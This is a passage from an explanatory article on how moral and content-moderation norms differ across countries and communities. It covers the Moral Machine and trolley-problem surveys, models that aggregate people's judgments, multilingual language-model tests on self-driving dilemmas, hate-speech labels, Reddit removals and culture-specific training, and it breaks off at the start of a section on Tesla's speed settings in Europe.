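The supplement to the article contains a chart of the nine AMCEs for all 130 countries. The approximate ranges, with the share of choices that each implies, are:

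| Preference | AMCE across countries | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65 to 85 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80 |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80 |
| High status over low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75 |
| Legal crossers over illegal | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73 |
| Fit over overweight | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63 |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65 |
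| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50 to 60 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.1 | 50 to 55 |

None of the stronger preferences reverses in any country. Respondents in every country spared the young more often than the old, including in the Eastern cluster, where this preference is weakest. Only the weakest preferences come close to reversing. Awad and colleagues say that respondents in nearly all countries preferred to spare women, so in a few countries that preference was absent or slightly reversed. With AMCEs so close to zero, it is hard to tell a real reversal from sampling error.

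Two people from different countries disagree about as often as two people from the same country. If 70 per cent of choices spare the young in one country and 80 per cent in another, two random choices differ 42 per cent of the time within the first country, 32 per cent within the second, and 38 per cent when one comes from each. Some of this disagreement comes from other features of the dilemmas, but knowing a respondent's country does little to help predict a single answer.

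A difference of degree can still reverse a decision when two preferences conflict. For example, a car might have to choose between saving one child and saving two old people. Most people would save the child in a country where they care more about age than numbers, and the two old people in a country where they care more about numbers. The towns in the earlier example also differed in degree, since people in both cared about pedestrians but only those in one cared enough to stop.

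Such reversals may be less common than the ranges in the table suggest, because countries with a strong preference for sparing the young also tended to have a strong preference for sparing more lives (a correlation of 0.65). The nine separate averages don't show how often the balance reverses. Measuring that would require comparing countries on dilemmas where the two preferences conflict.

### Correlations with institutions, individualism and inequality

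The team also compared each country's preferences with economic and cultural statistics. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how well a country's place in one ranking predicts its place in another:

| Country statistic | Preference that increases with it | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives over fewer | 0.50 |
| Individualism | Young over old | 0.43 |
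| Economic inequality | High status over low | 0.41 |
| National income per person | Legal crossers over illegal | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | Legal crossers over illegal | 0.30 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Women over men | 0.29 |

Awad and colleagues suggest reasons for some of these differences. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, which would weaken a preference for sparing the young. People in countries with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, so they may be more tolerant of someone who crosses illegally. The researchers say they are not trying to establish causes.

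The largest of these correlations, 0.50, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the countries' rankings, and 0.30 accounts for about a tenth. Knowing a country's individualism score would help an engineer guess its preferences slightly better, but the guess would still often be wrong.

Countries whose values differed more from those of the United States in a separate international survey also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers, with a correlation of 0.49. This is some evidence that the answers reflect culture and not just random clicking.

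### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can kill one person to save five. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. Each person saw all three versions in random order:

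- In Switch, a man can divert a runaway railway wagon onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the wagon saves them only because the body of the one person stops it.
- In Footbridge, the man can push a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path.

The versions differ in whether the victim's death is a side effect or the means of saving the others, and in whether the man has to use physical force.

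On average across countries, 81 per cent of participants chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier studies had found signs of this pattern but often had too few participants to detect the small gap between Switch and Loop. Awad and colleagues conclude that the order probably comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

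The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied between countries. The gap in acceptance between Switch and Loop was similar in all the countries with large samples, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied widely even among those countries. Culture may therefore affect feelings about pushing someone more than feelings about diverting a wagon.

The study also shows that comparing two countries can mislead. Researchers have often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that people in the East are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. These comparisons exaggerate the general gap, because the United States is among the most willing Western countries and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Asian countries also differ a lot from each other.

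The team explained the variation mainly by relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. People who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, at least in the Western countries where researchers have tested this. People may be more careful about holding such a view where friends are hard to replace. Relational mobility correlated with endorsing the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the link remained after the team controlled for individualism, income and religiosity.

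These figures come from only 23 countries, because nobody had measured relational mobility in the rest. The link was mostly due to the Asian countries, where the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95. Judging from the published statistics, there were only six Asian countries, so one or two unusual ones could have a large effect.

### A replication in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited 27,502 participants in 45 countries and grouped them into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They tested whether two findings from an American study held elsewhere. The first was that people find a sacrifice less acceptable when it requires personal force. The second was that this effect is larger when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, as in the footbridge dilemma.

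Participants rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 9, in a trolley problem and in a similar story about a speedboat. In both stories, personal force made the action less acceptable in all three clusters. For the trolley, it lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. In an exploratory comparison, people in every cluster also objected more when the death was a means rather than a side effect.

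Only the Western cluster showed strong evidence for the second finding. Bago and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit the claim that an effect exists than the claim that it doesn't. They counted a value above 10 as strong evidence for the effect, and a value near 1 favours neither claim. For the trolley problem, the Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern.

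The evidence is too weak to conclude that culture removes this effect in the East. The team calculated that it needed 1,800 participants per cluster, but after exclusions it had 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern. The Southern result became strong when the researchers kept participants who already knew the trolley problem, and the Eastern result also became strong when they excluded nobody. Neither cluster produced clear evidence with the speedboat story in any version of the analysis. More people in those clusters found the dilemmas confusing, and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

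The main analysis excluded 81 per cent of the participants, most often because they already knew the problem. This is a weakness because the remaining participants may have been less educated than those excluded, and stricter attention checks may have removed people who struggled with the text.

Bago and colleagues also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries. The Bayes factors were 1.2 for the trolley and 0.9 for the speedboat, so the data fit the prediction about as well as they fit no link. An unplanned analysis of all participants gave moderate support in one of the two stories. The team also did not find that people in collectivist countries were less willing to accept the sacrifice in general. The Moral Machine found a stronger link, with respondents from individualist countries showing a stronger preference for saving more lives. The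 two results are compatible, because a car that must hit one group or the other is a different case from a person who decides whether to push someone. But together they give a machine designer little reason to infer a country's moral judgments from its collectivism score.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part. In the trolley study, a third of the respondents may have been young, college-educated men. If such people differ less between countries than their neighbours do, the survey makes countries look more alike than they are. The bias could also vary from country to country. For example, the site had no Hindi or Indonesian version, so visitors from India or Indonesia had to use the pictures alone or read another language, and they may have been less typical of their country than French visitors were of France.

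Awad and colleagues tested the effect of self-selection in the United States. They grouped American respondents by age, gender, income and education, and weighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the census population. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which was already weak.

That is reassuring about the Americans, but the method assumes that, for example, older women who visited the site think like older women who didn't. Nobody repeated the check for the other 129 countries. The researchers point out that the differences between countries match known cultural regions and economic statistics. This is good evidence that the differences are not pure noise, though it doesn't establish their size. The researchers also argue that people interested in self-driving cars are likely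 to be the first to buy them. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word.

### No option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine's design forces visitors to discriminate. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to choose whom to spare in a dilemma between women and men, and the survey cannot record that view directly.

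To test this, they asked samples from the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. One group had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, while in the second, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

The third option mentioned no killing, which could have made it more attractive. In a second experiment, Bigman and Gray changed it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but for lawfulness 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obey the law. In a third experiment, 89.9 per cent would rather allow a car on the road that considers only features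 of the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considers personal features.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), of the Moral Machine team, responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that wording still had an effect, since support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions in the second experiment. They add that the equal-treatment option could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

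After their 13 decisions, visitors could also open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. Putting a slider in the middle meant that the factor shouldn't matter. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers, all of which had weak effects in the dilemmas. The most common position was not the middle for humans, numbers, age or lawfulness. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment on the sliders.

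The sliders are not a neutral test either, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, and people may have wanted to be consistent with those answers. The results were similar when the team charted only the sliders that users had moved, but a user who moves a slider a little may still be influenced by where it began.

The two studies' results still differ on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and old people equally. If 80 per cent of Moral Machine visitors had ignored age when choosing, the AMCE for age could have been at most 0.20, even if everyone else always spared the young. The actual figure was 0.49. Either the two samples differ a lot, or many people who say that age shouldn't matter save the child when they see both victims.

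The same comparison for gender shows that people express a far stronger preference when asked directly about men and women than when they judge dilemmas in which legality and the car's path vary too. Bigman and Gray's 87.7 per cent is equivalent to an AMCE of about 0.75, whereas no country in the Moral Machine has one much above 0.3.

This makes the differences between countries harder to interpret. Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so it is unknown whether support for equal treatment varies as much as the forced choices do. Two countries with different AMCEs for gender could both overwhelmingly want cars to ignore gender. Paulo and Bigman also argue that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and they prefer the concept of impartiality. For example, a car that disregards personal features could draw lots between two groups or save the larger one, and these policies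 can lead to different deaths.

### Certain deaths and hypothetical choices

In every Moral Machine dilemma, it is certain who is in front of the car and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. A real car has to act on probabilities. Suppose swerving would certainly kill an adult, while staying on course would have a 40 per cent chance of killing a child and would otherwise kill nobody. A visitor who always saves the child when both deaths are certain might still want the car to stay on course. The Moral Machine doesn't measure how people in any country weigh a possible death against a certain one.

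The answers also do not show how people behave. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the team say they could collect only stated preferences, because actual consumer choices could not yet be recorded. They wanted to find out, before self-driving cars went on sale, what the public would accept. Opinions are useful for that purpose even if people would act differently when driving.

This is a bigger problem for a machine that has to fit in with people on the street. Pelé and colleagues found that pedestrians in Strasbourg cross on red about twenty times as often as those in Nagoya. In the Moral Machine, France is in the Southern cluster and Japan in the Eastern one, and the average preference for sparing legal crossers was about the same in both clusters. The figures for the two countries may differ more than the cluster averages do. But a car that relied on the clusters could not have predicted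 that pedestrians in these two cities treat a red light so differently.

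## Does a model of one group's judgments predict another's?

The Moral Machine's averages describe how people in a country answer, but a self-driving car has to act in a particular dilemma that probably nobody has judged. Researchers have therefore fitted models to the answers to predict how people would judge new cases. How well such a model works for a particular country depends partly on how it combines different people's answers.

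### One model for 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system in which past visitors to the Moral Machine in effect vote on each new dilemma. They used 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, or about 14 each. The system works in four steps:

1. Visitors choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. A program fits a model to each visitor's choices.
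3. The program averages these models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the averaged model predicts how the visitors would rank the possible outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers. Most of them count characters of a certain type, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and the rest cover the size of the group, whether it is in the car and whether it is crossing legally. A voter's model is a list of 23 weights β, one for each number, and

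probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *z* = Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

Here Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve, so a score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 1 gives 84 per cent. Suppose a voter puts a weight of 0.9 on saving a child and 0.35 on saving an old person (both weights are invented). For one child against two old people, the score is 0.9 − (2 × 0.35) = 0.2, so the voter saves the child about 58 per cent of the time.

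Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support, will accept the outcome with the highest average score as a winner. The car therefore only has to calculate one score for each outcome, which takes a fraction of a second. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this theory to other ways of learning voters' preferences. It leaves open whether people could gain by lying about their preferences or by voting several times, which is easy on a public website.

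Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a slower vote that samples the individual models. The two chose the same winner in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes, and in 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with a full vote. But the individual models may still not predict what their voters want, and the researchers say they could not check this on the Moral Machine data. Each person's model has 23 weights fitted to about 14 answers, so many of these models must be poor. In a simulation with only ten weights, the system found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100.

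Averaging also hides differences between countries. Suppose 80 per cent of the voters come from one country, where the typical score in a dilemma is 0.5 in favour of the child, and 20 per cent come from another, where it is 1 in favour of the two old people. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in favour of the child, so the car saves the child in both countries, although about 84 per cent of choices in the second country would favour the old people.

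The system does not take the car's location into account, and a country's influence depends on how many of its people visited the website. In the data that Awad and colleagues analysed, the country with the most respondents had about 4,400 times as many as the country with the fewest that they included. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single average with a mixture of several models, mainly to improve accuracy. A mixture could represent the two countries' views separately, but someone would still have to decide which view applies on which road.

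Some of the team have used the same method with voters whom the decisions affect. A food charity in Pittsburgh has to decide which organisation receives each donation, and the voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. The norm is used among the people it was learned from, so transfer is hardly an issue.

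### Borrowing information from other people

One way to cope with few answers per person is to assume that people in a group resemble each other. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, did this for the Moral Machine. Their formula for a single choice is almost the same as the one above, but the weights apply to more abstract features, such as "young", "old" or "doctor", which several characters share. They then assumed that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average:

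weights of one person ~ Normal(average weights of the group, spread within the group)

The program estimates everyone's weights, the group's average and the spread at the same time. A person's estimated weights mostly follow their answers if they have answered many dilemmas, and stay close to the group's average if they have answered few. The spread also records which values go together. For example, a group that cares a lot about infants probably also cares a lot about pregnant women, so an answer about one helps estimate the weight on the other.

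Kim and colleagues trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the remaining five, with samples of 4 to 128 people. Its predictions improved as the sample grew, because each new person made the group's average more precise. Models with one set of weights for everybody also improved, but they did not capture the differences between individuals. A model that treated each person separately did not improve.

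The researchers treated each sample as one group, though a group in their model could equally be a country. They fitted the model to 99 people from Denmark but did not test whether Danish answers help to predict anyone else's. The same idea works one level higher, however, if the averages of different countries in turn vary around a worldwide average. For a single preference, the estimate for a country is then

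estimate = λ × local average + (1 − λ) × worldwide average

λ = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

Here *t* is the typical spread of the true values between countries, and *s* is the sampling error of the local average. A small local sample makes *s* large and λ small, which keeps the estimate near the worldwide average.

The preference for sparing the young shows how much this could help. The AMCE for age is 0.49 worldwide and ranges from about 0.4 to 0.6 between countries, so 0.05 is a reasonable guess for *t*. About 100 respondents give a sampling error of about 0.06. The typical errors would then be:

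| Local respondents | Weight on the local average (λ) | Error using local answers alone | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

With 10 or even 100 local respondents, the worldwide average predicts local judgments better than the local responses alone, and combining the two works better still. With 1,000 local respondents, data from other countries adds little.

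The combined estimate is less accurate for unusual countries. If a country's true value is 0.35 and it has 100 respondents, the combined estimate will be about 0.43 on average, because the method treats an unusual result as partly due to chance. The method also needs a good estimate of the spread between countries, which requires data from many of them. It can't correct an error that all the samples share, such as too many young men among the visitors.

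### Asking a language model in another language

A language model learns from text its developers collected, so its demonstrators are the people who wrote that text. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe most of these models as trained mainly on English text that reflects Western perspectives. Two studies from 2024 used the Moral Machine's dilemmas to test whether asking a model a question in another language, such as Swahili or Korean, draws out the views of people who speak that language.

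Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 short dilemmas in English about which of two groups a car should save, and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. Presenting the two groups in both orders gave 98,440 questions, which they call MultiTP. They tested 19 models. Models often refuse to choose who should die, so the team began each answer with words to the effect that the car "should save" and had the model complete it.

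For each model, they calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, and likewise for age, fitness and social status. They compared these six shares with the human ones:

misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences)

The score is 0 for a perfect match and about 2.45 for the worst possible one. Only three models scored below 0.6, all from Meta's Llama 3 family. GPT-4o Mini had the worst score. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model giving nearly the same answer every time, such as always saving humans over pets, whereas people are divided.

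This score is hard to interpret because an indecisive model can score better than a consistent one. Using rough worldwide values from the Moral Machine, a program that tossed a coin for every dilemma would score about 0.5. A program that always took the majority's side would score about 0.8, which is worse, even though it would agree with more people. If 75 per cent of choices spare the young, always sparing the young agrees with a randomly chosen answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for sparing the young at random in 75 per cent of cases and 50 per cent for a coin toss. The score suits a model that simulates a population, but when a model must decide what a car does, a poor score may only mean that the model is consistent.

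Jin and colleagues found that models' answers varied with the language of the question. The standard deviation between languages was 14.7 to 24.7, depending on the model, apparently in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B valued animals more when asked in Georgian or Filipino than in most other languages. People's choices seem to vary less between countries, since the share that spared the young ranged only from about 70 to 80 per cent across 130 countries. The comparison is rough, because the models' figure may combine all six preferences rather than just the preference for sparing the young.

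The answers were no worse in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.38 in Chinese, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese. English is over-represented in the training text, but the answers did not match English speakers better. This may be because the text contains little about such dilemmas in any language.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used fewer languages but stayed closer to the original survey. They generated 6,500 dilemmas with the Moral Machine's software and used its official translations into ten languages. They told each model that it was a self-driving car and must answer only "1" or "2". They dropped five of the 12 models for mostly refusing or giving unusable answers. Unusable answers spoiled 38 per cent of the sessions in Arabic but only 1 per cent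 in English.

Vida and colleagues grouped the languages by how similar each model's answers were across them. No model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters found among people. The models' answers varied by language but did not resemble those of each language's speakers.

Three of the remaining models answered more or less at random, yet their average error compared with human preferences (0.32 to 0.34) was smaller than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.39) and Llama 3 70B (0.67). Distance from the human averages is therefore a poor measure on its own.

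### The wording can reverse the answer

Two studies, one by Jin and colleagues and one by Vida and colleagues, built their questions from the same survey. Llama 3 70B was among the three models closest to human preferences in the first study but the furthest from them in the second, where it tended to save fewer people rather than more, and pets rather than humans.

The difference may come from what the model had to choose. Jin and colleagues asked whom the car should save. Vida and colleagues asked the model to pick one of two scenarios, each of which describes what the car does and who dies. If a model mistook the number of people killed for the number saved, it would seem to prefer killing more people. Neither team tested this explanation. Vida and colleagues report that an earlier study asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which case was "better for autonomous driving" and found that it saved more lives,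 while in their own test it saved fewer. They suspect the instructions caused the difference.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the task stays the same. Jin and colleagues wrote five versions of their question and tried them on two models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions led to the same choice in 75.9 per cent of cases. A gap between a model's answers in German and Korean could therefore come partly from the wording of the translations rather than from differences between Germans and Koreans.

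Both studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models' answers may be quite different. Anyone who tests newer models would need to try several wordings in each language before comparing languages.

### The language of a question and the country it comes from

Both studies varied the language and then compared the answers with data on countries. Jin and colleagues averaged the results for all the languages spoken in each country, weighted by their number of speakers. Vida and colleagues assigned each language to the cluster that contained most of the countries where it is official. They classed Portuguese as Western because Angola, Brazil and Portugal are in the Western cluster. Spanish was the only Southern language.

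Neither method can separate countries that share a language. A person in Singapore may ask a question in English and want an answer that suits Singapore, not Britain. Vida and colleagues suggest telling the model its location, for example that it is a self-driving car in Portugal, but leave this to future work.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) shows that English speakers in different countries can judge hate speech quite differently. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 English posts from social media. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether each post was hate speech, and the majority decided their country's label.

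The five countries gave the same label to 56.2 per cent of the posts. In another 25.5 per cent, one country disagreed with the other four, and the remaining 18.3 per cent split three to two. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7 per cent of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 per cent. For example, Australia and Britain labelled a complaint that Malays act "holier than thou" as hate speech, but Singapore, where many Malays live, did not.

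These differences limit how well any norm model can transfer. A classifier that reproduced South Africa's labels perfectly would still disagree with Singapore's on 26 per cent of the posts. Australia's labels would match Britain's more closely, but would still differ on about one post in six.

However, many of these errors would occur even if the countries did not differ. If 90 per cent of people everywhere consider a post hateful, two groups of five will reach the same majority verdict about 98 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent do, the groups will agree about 57 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance.

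For comparison, Lee and colleagues repeatedly formed two random groups of five from the 25 people who judged each post, regardless of country. Pairs of countries agreed less often than these random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation is at most about 1 percentage point, so the random groups must have agreed on at most about 81 per cent of posts, compared with 78.8 per cent for an average pair of countries. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Country matters more for some pairs. Singapore and South Africa, for example, agreed much less often than the random groups did.

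Factors other than nationality may explain part of the gap. The team recruited people through one website in Singapore, another in the United States and a third in the remaining countries, and users of these sites may differ in ways unrelated to nationality. Singapore's labels differed most from the others. Labels also varied significantly with race, gender and education, so country may not be the best way to group people. The posts were also unusually contentious, because the team searched for words that refer to commonly insulted groups. People from different countries would agree far more often on ordinary comments, most of which nobody finds hateful.

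Lee and colleagues read the disputed posts and found that people mostly disagreed because they understood sarcasm differently or let their own opinions on divisive topics affect their judgment. Some posts also required local knowledge, such as what a South African political party stands for or which people a slang word refers to.

The team then tested language models of the time on the same posts. The models matched the labels from Australia, Britain and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa. They also had difficulty when asked to judge a post as people in a particular country would. Naming the country does not help much if the model has learned little about how people there judge such posts.

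### What Reddit's communities remove

Norms also differ between groups that share a language, a website and often a country. On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators run separate communities called subreddits and remove comments that break the local rules. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) used 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits to identify which norms the subreddits share.

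To measure transfer, the team trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals to predict whether its moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran all 100 classifiers on each removed comment and counted how many predicted removal. If nearly all of them did, the comment probably breaks a norm that most of Reddit shares, and if only one did, the norm is probably local.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues sorted the norms into macro norms, which hold in most parts of Reddit, meso norms, which hold in certain groups of subreddits, and micro norms, which hold in a single, relatively unusual subreddit. The team's *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes macro norms as those broken by comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would remove. The team then used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they use, and reading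 by hand to identify eight such norms, including bans on racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and links to pornography.

Some of the eight widely shared norms are specific to Reddit. One covers comments that criticise or abuse moderators, and another covers verbal attacks on Reddit or particular subreddits. A norm that holds in 85 communities on one site may not hold outside it.

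Another of the eight covers opposing political views about Donald Trump, and which views are unwelcome depends on the subreddit. Communities can therefore share a norm against hostile political comments but disagree about which comments are hostile. A classifier that reads only the text could learn to remove any heated comment about Trump, and communities that remove opposite opinions would then appear to agree.

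The number of classifiers that predict a comment's removal is also only an estimate of how moderators would act, because moderators of one subreddit never saw most of the comments from the other 99. If each classifier had learned that swearing often leads to removal, most of them would predict that a rude comment will be removed, including those for communities that tolerate rudeness.

Removals are an incomplete record of norm violations even within one community. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimate that 6.25 per cent of all comments in 97 popular subreddits broke one of the eight norms in 2016, and 4.28 per cent in 2020–2021. Moderators removed about one in twenty of these comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory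 political comments, misogyny and vulgarity.

A classifier trained on removals could therefore learn that nineteen out of twenty violations are acceptable. It would learn what moderators noticed and had time to deal with, so two subreddits with the same norm but different numbers of moderators would produce different training data. Park and colleagues also left out comments that break only a subreddit's own rules, which they describe as a tension between local and shared norms. Their method finds personal attacks in any community but misses comments that are unacceptable only in a particular one.

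### Telling a model the norm, or training it on the norm

Developers can give a model a country's norms in writing rather than rely on it having learned them from its training text. The simplest way is to put the norms in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared this with CultureRL, their method of training the model on the norms, for nine countries, including Argentina and the United States.

The researchers took the norms from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and work. They kept 62 questions on which the most common answer differs between countries, using GPT-4o to help select those related to core values. For each country, they turned the most common answer to each question into a sentence. One for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

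They then trained a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with the norms for that country on the same subject. An answer earns 1 point if it supports a norm, loses 1 if it contradicts one, and gets 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. Training then uses the difference from the average of the batch:

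advantage = (reward − average reward of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and −1, their advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The model becomes more likely to give answers like the first two and much less likely to give the last.

Zhao and colleagues tested the results in three ways. One compares the model's answers to World Values Survey questions with the actual spread of answers in the country. Another measures the distance from published scores for each country on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. The last tests how well the model detects hate speech and other offensive content in nine languages, one for each country. The averages over the nine countries are:

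| Method | Match with survey answers (higher is better) | Distance from cultural scores (lower is better) | Offensive content (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Norms in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| Trained on example answers, one country | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, one country | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| Trained on example answers, all nine | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
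| CultureRL, all nine | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

Putting norms in the prompt helped slightly on the survey questions but hurt performance on the other two tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the statements about values distracted the model from judging whether a text was offensive. They also note that prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions. A model this small follows them poorly by current standards, so the result is little evidence of how a frontier model would respond to the same list of norms.

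Training with rewards worked better than training on example answers, and models trained on all nine countries matched the survey answers better than models trained on one. For CultureRL, joint training did better in every country except Iraq. The joint model also had nine times as many training questions, so part of the improvement could come from more practice in answering survey questions rather than from other groups' answers. The largest gain was for the United States, from 76.7 to 84.7, although American views are probably the best represented in the original model.

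The survey test also favours CultureRL the most, because CultureRL's norms come from the same survey. The improvement on the other two tests is better evidence that the model learned something more general. But the test on offensive content treats each language as if it belonged to one country, and the CREHate results show that English speakers in different countries often disagree about hate speech.

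The reward has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o-mini's scores matched Zhao and colleagues' own on only 81 per cent of the 101 answers they checked, all of which were about Chinese norms. Second, a norm here is just the most common answer to a survey question, so if 55 per cent of a country gives one answer, the model loses a point for expressing what the other 45 per cent think. The survey also mostly records what people value themselves, which may differ from what they expect of others.

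This matters when an individual asks for advice. One test question was whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms answered yes, on the grounds that looking after one's family is a fundamental responsibility in Iraqi culture. The model trained on example answers called the decision complex and listed things to consider. GPT-4o compared such pairs of answers and usually judged CultureRL's more suitable, but the team had given it the country's norms as a guide, so its judgments favored the quality CultureRL was trained for. An Iraqi who has left an abusive family might find the list of considerations more useful.

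### Which judgments carry over

A judgment is likely to carry over when the majority in the source population is large compared with the usual differences between populations. In the Moral Machine, a clear majority of choices in every country spared the young, so a model trained in any one country would predict the majority's choice in the others. The preference for sparing women was weaker and almost vanished in some countries, so a model trained where it was strongest would predict a clear preference in countries that barely have one.

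By the same reasoning, a model of hate speech or online comments should transfer better on clear cases. A racist insult breaks the rules of most subreddits, while a sarcastic joke about a local party may need a reader from that place to judge it. A norm model could also flag some contested cases without data from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues found that Moral Machine visitors in the United States took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50 per cent, which suggests that the model is uncertain about cases that people also find hard.

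But broad agreement within one group doesn't show that another group will judge the same way. For example, nearly everyone who arrived on red in Nagoya waited, so if a model were trained only there, nothing in the training data would lower its confidence in Strasbourg, where most people crossed. Engineers therefore need recordings or answers from several populations to tell which of a model's confident judgments are safe to use in a new one. Even a few dozen people in each place would help, if the places differ as much as the ones where the model will be used.

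## When local habit, law and principle conflict, which should the machine follow?

Even good local data can conflict, because what people do, what they say people ought to do, and what the law or a general principle requires can all differ. Suppose that on a road with a limit of 50 km/h most drivers do 57, most of them tell a survey that people should keep to the limit, and the police fine anyone they catch above 55. A policy cloned from these drivers would do 57. A norm model fitted to the survey would favour 50, as would a planner constrained by the traffic code. When engineers choose a training method, they also choose which of these standards the car follows, perhaps without noticing.

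European regulators spent much of 2026 arguing about a case of this kind.

### Tesla's speed settings in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways while a human driver watches the road. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve it. RDW stresses that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

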